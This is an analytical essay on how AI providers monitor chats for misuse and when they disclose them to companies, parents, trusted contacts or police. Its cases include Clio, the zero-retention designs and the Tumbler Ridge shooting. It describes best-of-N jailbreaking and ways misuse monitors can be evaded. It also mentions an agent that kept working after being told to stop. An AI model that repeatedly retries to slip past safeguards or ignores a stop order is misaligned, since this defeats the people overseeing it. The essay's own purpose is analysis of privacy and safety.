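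Stopping coordinated misuse requires finding the accounts involved. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so reading them one at a time would have revealed nothing wrong. Clio put the conversations in one large group, and Anthropic removed the accounts after staff investigated. Clio also found accounts that used an identical elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude.

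A research run can also start such an investigation. When a run reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company routinely passes the aggregate data to its safety team. At this point the data doesn't identify anyone. If the team then looks for the people behind the data, a second information flow begins.

| | Aggregate finding | Account investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Analysts, outside researchers or the public | Authorised safety staff |
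| Information subject | Everyone in the group, unnamed | A particular account holder |
| Information type | A description and a count | Conversations and account details |
| Transmission principle | Only in aggregate, with small groups dropped | Suspicion that the account broke the rules |

Aggregate analysis is acceptable largely because nobody can tell that a given user is in a particular group. That reason no longer applies once an employee opens the user's account, so a provider can't cite Clio's privacy tests to defend the investigation. It has to justify the investigation as it would any human review of a flagged chat.

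The evidence also differs from an ordinary flag because the user looks suspicious for resembling other people. If 3% of conversations are in the wrong group, a group of 1,000 contains about 30 that don't belong. Someone who copied a popular prompt from a forum could look like part of a network. Anthropic says it takes no automated action based solely on Clio's groups, which addresses the problem if reviewers look for evidence beyond the resemblance.

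The spam network is a good reason to trace accounts, since keyword requests reveal little about anyone's life and the abuse was invisible in any one chat. It is a weaker reason to remove the protections from every safety run. Anthropic drops the size limits to find violators, and a network of three accounts would fall below them. But Tamkin and colleagues describe both the spam and the role-play groups as large, so a first pass with the limits in place would probably have found them. Staff could then have lifted the protections only for those groups and kept them for Dana's.

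## Storing business customers' data for misuse detection

Clio could find a spam network because Anthropic still had the conversations to compare. Some business customers had zero data retention arrangements, which prevented this kind of comparison. Under these arrangements, a provider does not routinely keep prompts or answers after processing a request, which makes it easier for banks, hospitals and law firms to use AI on records they must protect. Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, and it could store text to comply with the law or combat misuse.

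In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that this kept them from detecting some kinds of misuse, but for a few months they disagreed about what to do.

### From 30-day retention to storage by the customer

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, these models' prompts and outputs are stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Customers could keep zero data retention on older models.

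The change was especially awkward on Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models. Until then, Bedrock had kept conversations inside AWS, so the company that made a model never saw them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted Fable 5 had to share their prompts with Anthropic, whose staff might review them. One Reddit user with health data had the legally required contract with AWS but not with Anthropic. The security researcher Chris Farris worried that US authorities could now demand European customers' data from Anthropic, although AWS is also an American company.

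Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models from Bedrock, citing a US export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned on different terms. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS now stores the data, AWS staff may review flagged traffic, and Anthropic receives none of it. The retention period was still 30 days, but the data now went to AWS, which these customers had already vetted.

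Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. It also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. On August 19 OpenAI moved to keep zero retention instead. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff see the text. Citing Bloomberg, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* names Microsoft and Databricks among the early customers.

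A day later, according to The Stack, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic posted that the two companies had arrived at the same solution. Anthropic announced it on September 1 as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data themselves. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention.

Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on November 23. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the beta works on Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service to follow. OpenAI had planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Web searches found no evidence of either, so the August preview seems to be the fullest public account of OpenAI's design.

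### Why checking one request at a time can fail

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question for good reasons, but together they could be preparation for an attack. A system that checks each request and then discards it can't connect them.

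Anthropic also mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If each attempt has a hypothetical 0.5% chance of success, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that stops 99.5% of attempts therefore does little against someone who can keep trying.

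This example is a weaker argument for storing text than it first appears. Nearly 500 of the attempts would fail, and Anthropic already kept its classifiers' results for customers with zero data retention, so a burst of flags from one account should be visible without the prompts. Stored text matters more in Houze's example, where neither question might trigger a flag.

Two sets of terms on Bedrock differ in the same way. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. For Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption. Keeping only flagged traffic exposes far fewer conversations, but it could miss an attack made up of questions that each look innocent.

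AI agents strengthen the argument for looking across sessions. Pogorelec reports that in an operation Anthropic described in September, an agent targeted about 50 organisations, delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Sometimes the customer is the victim, as when someone steals and uses the customer's login. There may also be no attacker, only an agent that keeps working after someone has told it to stop.

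Neither company reports in its announcement how many attacks it caught from stored text after single-request checks missed them, or how many flags were false. A patient attacker could also spread the work over more than 30 days.

Anthropic's own exemption raises a further doubt, because the company let some customers use the same models for months without the retention it had called essential. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the exemption to customers' internal business applications, keeps the real-time classifiers running and lets Anthropic withdraw the arrangement. These precautions are sensible, but they also suggest that the danger depends heavily on who the customer is. If so, a rule for every organisation was broader than necessary.

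### Following two questions through each system

Suppose an engineer at a bank asks a model on Monday about a flaw in the bank's payment software, and on Thursday asks how an intruder might avoid a monitoring tool.

Under the standard rule on its own platform, Anthropic stores both conversations and deletes them after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. By default its staff can't read them. If an automated system flags the pair, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open both conversations, which creates a log entry that reviewers can't alter. Some customers can add their own encryption keys and inspect a record of access.

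With Private Safety Processing, the text stays on infrastructure that the bank controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that the bank controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both versions, OpenAI's software reads the two conversations together. If it finds a risk, the bank gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't open the conversations. The bank investigates in its own records and can send OpenAI relevant material if it wants to appeal.

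Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can put the text in the bank's existing cloud storage, under the bank's encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Pogorelec writes that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners then keep a copy. The automated monitor scans a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists what the monitor looks for, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials.

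When the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a notice that contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects the notice, opens the conversations in its own storage, and then reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). For customers who use Bedrock or Google's service, the cloud company runs the monitor, and the data stays in that company's environment.

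| | 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who may read flagged text | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, or AWS staff on Bedrock | The customer's staff | The customer's security team |
| What the AI company's staff receive | The flagged conversation, if Anthropic stores it | A category and a severity | The customer's report |
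| Transmission principle | The customer accepts storage in order to use the model; a person reads only after a flag | Software reads everything; OpenAI's staff see text only if the customer shares it | Software reads everything; the customer investigates and reports back |

The last column describes a customer that has chosen every protection. A bank that wants storage in its own account, its own keys and fully automated review has to switch on each option separately. Anthropic's September announcement doesn't cover how a customer appeals, whether Anthropic gets its own copy of a flag, or what happens if the customer never reports back.

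The two newer systems still read every covered conversation automatically, but they change which people can read it afterwards. The meaning of "zero data retention" has also shifted slightly, since the customer now holds the text for a time. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia explains that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

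### The exception for suspected child abuse images

OpenAI makes one exception to its promise that staff never see a customer's content. If its systems flag an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image, even under zero data retention, so that a person can review it and the company can report it. OpenAI cites its legal duty to report such material. On Bedrock, AWS may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives such reports. Anthropic's September announcement doesn't mention child sexual abuse material.

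The transmission principle here is a legal duty, so the customer can't negotiate it away. The most important information subject is the child, whose interests are a strong reason to override the customer's confidentiality. Human review matters because a children's hospital or a lawyer in an abuse case could upload such an image for a legitimate purpose. AWS says it reviews the image only to determine whether it is abuse material, which keeps the exception narrow. A provider would need another justification to read the rest of the lawyer's file.

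### What the customer still has to trust

Under 30-day retention, the bank trusts Anthropic to ensure that reviewers open only what they should, to keep a complete log, and to delete the data on time. The bank also accepts that a court could order Anthropic to hand over whatever it still holds.

Customer-held keys reduce that exposure, but the provider's software can still read the text. The monitor needs a readable copy, as the model did when it answered. The bank therefore has to trust that the software sends OpenAI only a category and a severity. That promise is narrower than one about the conduct of every employee, and in principle it is easier to check.

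Outsiders can't yet check Private Safety Processing. The Next Web pointed out in August that the technical details were not public. Gogia thinks verifying such a system is the hard part, since security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses some tools that could help. Confidential computing runs a program in protected memory that the machine's operator can't read, and remote attestation gives a customer cryptographic evidence of which program is running. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A new version might replace the monitor the day after a customer verifies it. OpenAI's preview doesn't specify whether Private Safety Processing uses either tool.

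### What the provider can no longer investigate

A criminal and an engineer whose job is to attack the bank's own systems would both produce the same signal, "cyber, high severity". If the conversations were kept for 30 days, a reviewer could read them and perhaps tell the two apart. Without them, OpenAI's staff would have to guess, ask the bank or act on the signal alone.

The bank can often judge better because it knows whether it hired the engineer to do this. Anthropic's related reason for handing over the review is that many of its customers work under rules about who may see legal, financial or drug-safety records, and their own teams already have clearance.

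But the customer may have reasons not to investigate thoroughly, because discovering that an employee attacked another company could be expensive and embarrassing. If the attacker is the customer itself, perhaps through a front company, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would send the warning to the attacker. Screening customers before they join reduces this danger, and the checks on individual requests continue. OpenAI's design handles this case somewhat better because OpenAI gets its own signal and can act without the customer's cooperation.

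That independence makes mistakes more harmful to honest customers. Suppose OpenAI suspends a law firm's account over questions about a client's hacking case. The firm can appeal by sharing the conversations, but if they are privileged, it has to choose between keeping its client's confidence and regaining access to the model. OpenAI calls the sharing voluntary, and formally it is, but consent means less when a firm that refuses will lose a tool it depends on. An independent reviewer, bound by the firm's duty of confidence, could settle some of these appeals without showing OpenAI the text, but OpenAI's preview doesn't mention one.

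The provider also learns less from its mistakes. Anthropic can't use the data in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to train its classifiers, and its staff can't read falsely flagged text to see what caused the error, so they depend on customers to report errors accurately. New kinds of attack are even harder to detect, because an automated monitor may have no category for them, and a person who might have noticed something odd never sees the text. It's also unclear whether either monitor can combine evidence from different customers. OpenAI wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts, but its preview doesn't explain how this would work if each account's data were stored by a different company.

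How much protection is lost depends on how often the provider's reviewers used to catch misuse that software and the customer would both have missed. Neither company has published that figure. The loss is probably small for a bank with a capable security team, but a ten-person company with nobody to read the alerts could lose most of the protection.

### Businesses negotiated, and consumers did not

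Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Eight members of a financial-security group helped define the terms. The group's president, Scott DePasquale, said the terms covered "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

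Nobody offered consumers a comparable choice. Anthropic told users of its Free, Pro and Max plans that the June rule didn't affect them because the company already kept their conversations. OpenAI's zero data retention does not apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Private Safety Processing won't change that. A person who writes to ChatGPT about suicide therefore can't keep a safety reviewer from reading the conversation, even though a bank can keep OpenAI's staff from reading a draft contract.

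Some of this difference is reasonable. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works because the person who investigates is usually not the person under suspicion. A consumer version would send the warning to the user, who might be the one planning the attack. OpenAI's design would be easier to adapt because the provider still gets a signal, but a category and a severity are weak grounds for banning someone and far from enough for a report to the police. Human review protects consumers from mistaken bans and police reports, and they have no security team to do that review for them.

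Other business terms would work just as well for consumers. A fixed deletion date for unflagged chats doesn't require a security team, and neither does a tamper-proof log of employee access to conversations. Anthropic already lets some organisations see a record of access to their data, and Christakis proposed much the same for consumers, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the obstacle. Banks could threaten to leave, and Anthropic had said openly that it feared losing customers over retention, but individual chatbot users rarely have that leverage.

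### The customer is often not the person in the records

The businesses that negotiated these terms were mostly protecting other people's information. Suppose a hospital pharmacist pastes a poisoned patient's notes into an AI model and asks several questions about the toxin. That week, on the same work account, she also asks whether her own antidepressant could be making her tired. The monitor flags the toxin questions as possible weapons research, and someone opens the surrounding conversations, including the one about her antidepressant.

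If Anthropic stores the text, the person who reads it may be an approved reviewer at Anthropic. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the reader is a member of the hospital's security team. The patient is probably better off with the second arrangement, since the notes stay with the hospital that already holds them. A security analyst has no part in the patient's care, but hospitals have rules for staff who come across medical records.

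The pharmacist may well be worse off, because the hospital decides her shifts and promotions, while a reviewer at Anthropic is a stranger with no influence on her career. In terms of contextual integrity, her question about medication has reached her employer, a recipient she would probably never have chosen. Many employers already monitor work accounts, so she may have expected this without accepting it.

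Employers could already log prompts before 2026. The new systems give them a reason to do so, because the monitor needs stored text. A hospital that kept no record under the old zero data retention would now hold a searchable archive of what its staff asked. Managers might want to use it in a disciplinary case, and an opposing lawyer might want it for a lawsuit. Neither company's announcement mentions a rule limiting customers to safety uses or a duty to tell employees that the archive exists.

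A business's clients may also hear less about the monitoring. Anthropic's customers complained that entrusting their data to another company would mean notifying all their clients and changing contracts. Keeping the data in their existing cloud storage avoids much of that work, but clients may then not be told that an AI company's software looks for misuse in their files.

The hospital could prevent most of these problems by letting the security team open only flagged conversations, keeping the archive away from managers, deleting it on a fixed date and telling staff about it in advance. Anthropic's design includes the access controls and audit logs to do this, but the hospital decides whether to do it. The pharmacist and the patient took no part in the negotiations and may never see the policy that their protection now depends on.

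## Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

An adult ChatGPT user can name one person, called a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems at risk of suicide. Alerts about a teenager go to a parent or guardian who has linked their account to the teenager's.

### How the two alerts work

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation, and the controls start when the other accepts. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, software looks for signs of serious self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers then judges whether the teenager is in acute distress. If the reviewers think so, OpenAI notifies the parent by email, text message or push notification.

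OpenAI has since added alerts on other subjects. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager for breaking its rules on violence, as Moon reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced notices about eating disorders.

The feature for adults followed in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Reviewers then read the exchange, usually aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send a notice. The launch post gave self-harm as the trigger, but OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*,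 mentions only suicide.

| | Parental alert | Trusted contact |
|---|---|---|
| Information subject | A teenager with a linked account | An adult with a personal account |
| Trigger | Signs of serious self-harm or an eating disorder, or a ban over violence | Talk of suicide that suggests serious danger |
| Human review first | Yes, for self-harm and violence | Yes |
| What the recipient learns | The general concern, any ban, and where to find help | That suicide came up in a worrying way, and how to check in |
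| What stays private | The conversation | The conversation |
| Warning to the user at the time | None described | Yes, before a person reads the chat |
| Ending the arrangement | Either side can unlink, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does | Either side can withdraw at any time |

The warning to adults is unusual because OpenAI promises that, without it, no reviewer will read the conversation and OpenAI will not alert the contact. The promise presumably covers only reviews for the trusted contact feature, since staff also read chats that software flags for violence. Even so, the warning is close to the notice of human review that Christakis wanted providers to give.

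### Self-harm without the police

OpenAI tells the police about imminent and credible threats to other people. When an adult user is the one in danger, OpenAI relies on ChatGPT's replies, which list local crisis services and, in the most serious cases, urge the user to get emergency help. OpenAI does not describe alerting anyone outside the company unless the user has named a trusted contact.

The position is less clear for teenagers. When OpenAI announced its version for under-18s, it said it might involve the police "in rare cases of acute distress", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also mentions giving emergency responders the information they need to protect a teenager. The help page on parental controls doesn't explain when either would happen.

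If OpenAI alerts nobody, ChatGPT's reply is the company's only way to direct the user to help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by an arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that the teen version failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals called for in the tests. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts needed a referral.

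Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, seems to have done better. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read 600 real conversations with Ash and found suicidal or self-injury content in six. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. That is too few cases to establish how reliable it is, and the institute's scripted prompts may have been harder to handle.

### A parent may be the danger

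In contextual integrity terms, the two alerts have the same sender and nearly the same type of information, but they differ in the recipient and how that person became one. An adult is unlikely to nominate someone who is hurting them. A teenager usually lives with the parent who receives the alert, depends on them for money and housing, and may be writing to ChatGPT about them.

In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists, psychologists and others who work with vulnerable young people, and showed them invented messages from children and real chatbot replies. Some participants objected to replies that assumed a parent was safe to tell. One pointed out that a child may be going hungry because of a parent's addiction, and another said that in some communities telling parents about a teenage pregnancy could be "life-threatening".

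When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one participant thought this could be very dangerous and another endorsed it. If professionals can read the same exchange and disagree about whether a parent is safe, OpenAI's reviewers will sometimes get it wrong too. The participants were also judging advice, which a child can ignore, whereas an alert gives the child no choice about whether the parent is told.

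Cha and colleagues warn that a guardian who monitors a young person could be the person harming them. A reviewer might notice signs of this, because a teenager who expresses distress in a conversation may also describe its cause. But OpenAI's help page gives no rule for withholding an alert when a teenager describes abuse at home.

Teenagers have some say because they can refuse an invitation. A teenager with a violent father could invite their mother instead, although OpenAI allows only one linked adult at a time and can't stop her from telling him. Refusing may also be unrealistic if a parent makes linking a condition of having a phone. Teenagers can unlink later, but the parent gets a notice, which may provoke the conversation they wanted to avoid.

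### Consent before a crisis

Psychiatrists sometimes help patients write instructions for a future crisis, such as whom to call and which treatment to use. People call the binding kind a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The idea is that people can judge what they will need better when they are well than when they are in despair.

Trusted Contact uses part of this idea. A user who nominates a sister has time to consider how she would react, and OpenAI recommends talking to her first. If ChatGPT later alerts her, the user has already chosen her for this kind of emergency, which is much better evidence of consent than a click on the terms of service.

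But OpenAI lets the user remove the contact at any time, and the warning before human review gives them an obvious moment to do so. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing the contact at that point would stop the notice. If it would, the user's wishes during the crisis override their earlier decision to name a contact, and some people will cancel the help they had arranged. If it wouldn't, OpenAI should make that clear when the user signs up.

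Advance consent also goes out of date. A partner chosen as the trusted contact may since have become an ex, and a notice about suicide could then give that person power over the user. A yearly reminder to confirm the choice would take little effort.

The main weakness of alerts to chosen contacts is that people must sign up while they are well enough to plan. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, those with the most severe problems were the least willing to have a chatbot escalate a crisis. They may also be the least likely to name a contact, and someone who is alone has nobody to name.

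A teenager's agreement to link accounts is weaker evidence of consent to safety notices. The agreement also covers other settings, including quiet hours and limits on image generation, and the notices are on by default. A 14-year-old who accepts the invitation so they can get on with their homework may not be thinking about suicide.

### What parents and experts want

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked adults to react to real conversations from Character.ai, a service on which users talk to invented characters. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 had donated their logs, and the researchers chose eight excerpts. After five pilot interviews, they interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology, all living in the United States, and showed each person four of the excerpts. The interviews took place between May and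 August 2025.

The experts wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. For ordinary sadness or loneliness, they preferred the chatbot to suggest a helpline or other support. One expert argued that no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for their parents. Many of the parents also wanted to be notified about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one wanted to hear about "even the most minor conversation".

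Parents often rated an exchange as high risk after a single mention of suicide, while experts looked at whether such remarks recurred or grew worse. This difference shrinks when a teenager is explicit about suicide. One expert said that a chatbot should respond to talk of suicide as a counsellor would in a session, and report it. Another said that it should first suggest a hotline after a passing remark, then tell the parents if a pattern emerged.

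The sample is small, and an "expert" could be someone with a relevant degree recruited through an online panel. Companion characters also produce more romance and role-play than ChatGPT does. The study is better evidence of how the two groups reason than of how many people hold each view.

Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, also found that parents wanted alerts. They showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a dozen invented exchanges, each a single question and answer. In one, a child asks whether they can climb on the roof to see the stars better. Most of the parents wanted a real-time notice, such as a text message, when their child raised a sensitive or potentially worrying topic.

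The researchers chose exchanges that looked harmless but had worried some parents, so the interviews were likely to elicit concern. A parent of a six-year-old may reasonably want to know if their child asks about the roof. The same rule would report a 17-year-old's questions about contraception, and a parent who wants that alert has not had to weigh it against the possibility that their child will stop asking.

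Neither study asked teenagers about alerts. Yu and colleagues cite older research in which parents believed that no digital possession should be exempt from monitoring, while teenagers strongly defended the privacy of their text messages. They also cite an analysis that found 76% of children's reviews of parental-control apps gave one star. People who write reviews are often annoyed, and many of those apps monitor far more than ChatGPT's alerts do, so the ratings don't show that teenagers would reject an alert limited to suicide.

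Surveying teenagers about these alerts would be difficult. Cha and colleagues note that research with minors often requires parental consent, which tends to exclude those at highest risk, and that children may hold back when researchers can't promise confidentiality. A survey that required parental consent would therefore miss many of the teenagers with the most reason to fear an alert.

### Whether alerts arrive

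However well an alert protects privacy, it is useless if OpenAI never sends it. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether alerts were sent by creating more than a dozen new accounts for invented teenagers and linking each to a parent account. The testers then held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, even though the conversations included explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

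OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and later added this to a help page. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not publish how many accounts were in each group.

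Suppose only six accounts had been linked long enough. If OpenAI sent an alert for half of all such conversations, the chance that all six would produce none is

$$0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

So even a handful of valid tests would suggest that OpenAI misses many first disclosures. The three-hour delay is also a problem, because a parent who links accounts out of fear gets no protection during the hours they were worried about.

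The institute did get four alerts from accounts it had used for weeks. Before the August launch of the teen version, testers sent 990 prompts from one account and got two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first disclosure that called for crisis help. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account and got one alert about suicide and self-harm and one about eating, each within an hour of testing on that subject.

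The rate of two alerts for 450 prompts is a poor measure of how well the alerts worked. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but the bar for messaging a parent is higher, and a parent doesn't need a separate message for each prompt. A better measure is how soon the parent hears about each serious problem. The second account did fairly well by that measure, except that testers kept writing about suicide and eating disorders afterwards and no further alert came.

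The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, someone who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert. The institute may be right, but the new accounts also used the free version, while the accounts that produced alerts were paid. Reviewers may also have doubted that some of the scripted conversations were real. Repeating the test on free and paid accounts, all linked for a day, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

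Faster alerts are possible. The institute reports that explicit disclosures to some mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The institute also has an interest to declare. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that its funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates.

One of the invented teenagers, Amara, complicates the institute's verdict. She is 14, her mother is dead, and she lives with an abusive father. One message that testers sent as the four characters was "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now". The institute counted the missing alert as a failure in her case as in the others. Somebody should have helped Amara, but an alert from OpenAI to her father might have put her in more danger.

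### Missed alerts and false alarms

People who want more alerts argue that a missed alert can lead to a death, while a false alarm causes only brief awkwardness. Cha and colleagues cite a New York Times report about a suicidal teenager who confided in ChatGPT. Without an alert, a parent may have no way to learn what a child has told only a chatbot.

A simple calculation makes the argument precise. Let $p$ be the probability that a teenager is in serious danger, $B$ the good that an alert does if they are, and $C$ the harm that it does if they are not. An alert does more good than harm on average if

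$$p\,B > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a correct alert does 50 times as much good as a false one does harm, OpenAI should send one whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Among alerts just above that threshold, about 49 would be false for each one that was correct. When OpenAI introduced the feature, it said that "we might sometimes raise an alarm when there isn't real danger", as quoted in CTV News' *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teen safety*.

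The ratio of 50 is invented, and both the benefit of an alert and the harm of a false alarm are uncertain. The benefit depends on what parents do next, and OpenAI has not published evidence that its notices prevent harm. It cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide, but a message from a company is not the same as connection. The harm of a false alarm includes more than the awkward evening. Afterward, a teenager may unlink the accounts or stop confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI then can't detect the next crisis, so sending too many alerts can also put lives at risk.

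Dangerous parents change the calculation less than one might expect. Suppose that one parent in ten makes a real crisis worse by as much as each of the others makes it better. The average benefit falls from 50 to

$$0.9 \times 50 - 0.1 \times 50 = 40$$

and the threshold rises only from 2.0% to 2.4%. A company that looked at the average would hardly alter its policy. Yet for a teenager like Amara, every correct alert does harm, and no threshold can fix that. OpenAI would have to send the alert to somebody else.

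### Judging the two designs

Trusted Contact is the easiest to defend of the disclosures considered so far. The user chooses the recipient and is notified before a person reads the chat, and the alert reveals only a general concern. It also has support from an older norm, since it resembles the emergency contact that people give to a school or an employer. Its weakness is that it protects only people who sign up.

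Alerts to parents are justified when a teenager seems to be in serious danger of suicide. Parents are responsible for their children's safety, most would help, and even the cautious experts in Yu and colleagues' study accepted disclosure in a crisis. Alerts about the wider list of topics that parents want are much harder to justify, because the danger is smaller and the teenager loses just as much privacy. Eating disorders fall between the two. They can be fatal, and an adult needs to know if a teenager keeps fainting, but an alert about ordinary dieting would go beyond disclosure in a crisis.

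The best change would be to let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, whom reviewers could alert instead if a chat suggests that the linked parent is dangerous. OpenAI already has the software for this but offers it only to adults, even though people under 18 have the least choice about whom they live with. If a teenager has named nobody, Cha and colleagues suggest connecting them to vetted services such as crisis lines or youth charities.

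OpenAI could also warn teenagers before alerting a parent, as it does with adults before an alert. Some teenagers would then tell the parent themselves, or explain why that parent must not know. Others would use the time to hide what they were doing, so reviewers should be able to skip the warning when the danger is immediate.

The alerts could give parents slightly more information. Both groups in Yu and colleagues' study wanted context and guidance instead of raw transcripts, but the alerts the institute received did not include the time of the conversation. Without it, a parent can't tell whether their child was in danger last night or last week. Adding the time would reveal almost nothing about what the teenager wrote, and it could determine whether the parent checks on them immediately or makes a doctor's appointment.

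## Reporting users to the police

If a user seems likely to hurt somebody else, a provider may report the conversation to the police instead of alerting a relative. A report can save a life, but it can also bring armed officers to someone who was only venting and turn private words into evidence. In the best-known case, OpenAI decided not to report a user who later killed eight people. In two other cases, a provider went to the authorities and an arrest followed.

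### A ban and no call

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. According to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

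On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

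OpenAI acknowledges all of this, but how it reached its decision is disputed. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the company confirmed staff had considered a referral. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to act.

The government of British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested the claim (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's account of the refusal relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The lawsuit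 and the Journal are therefore not independent sources. Other plaintiffs blame OpenAI's global affairs team, which is led by a political strategist. OpenAI denies their claims, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

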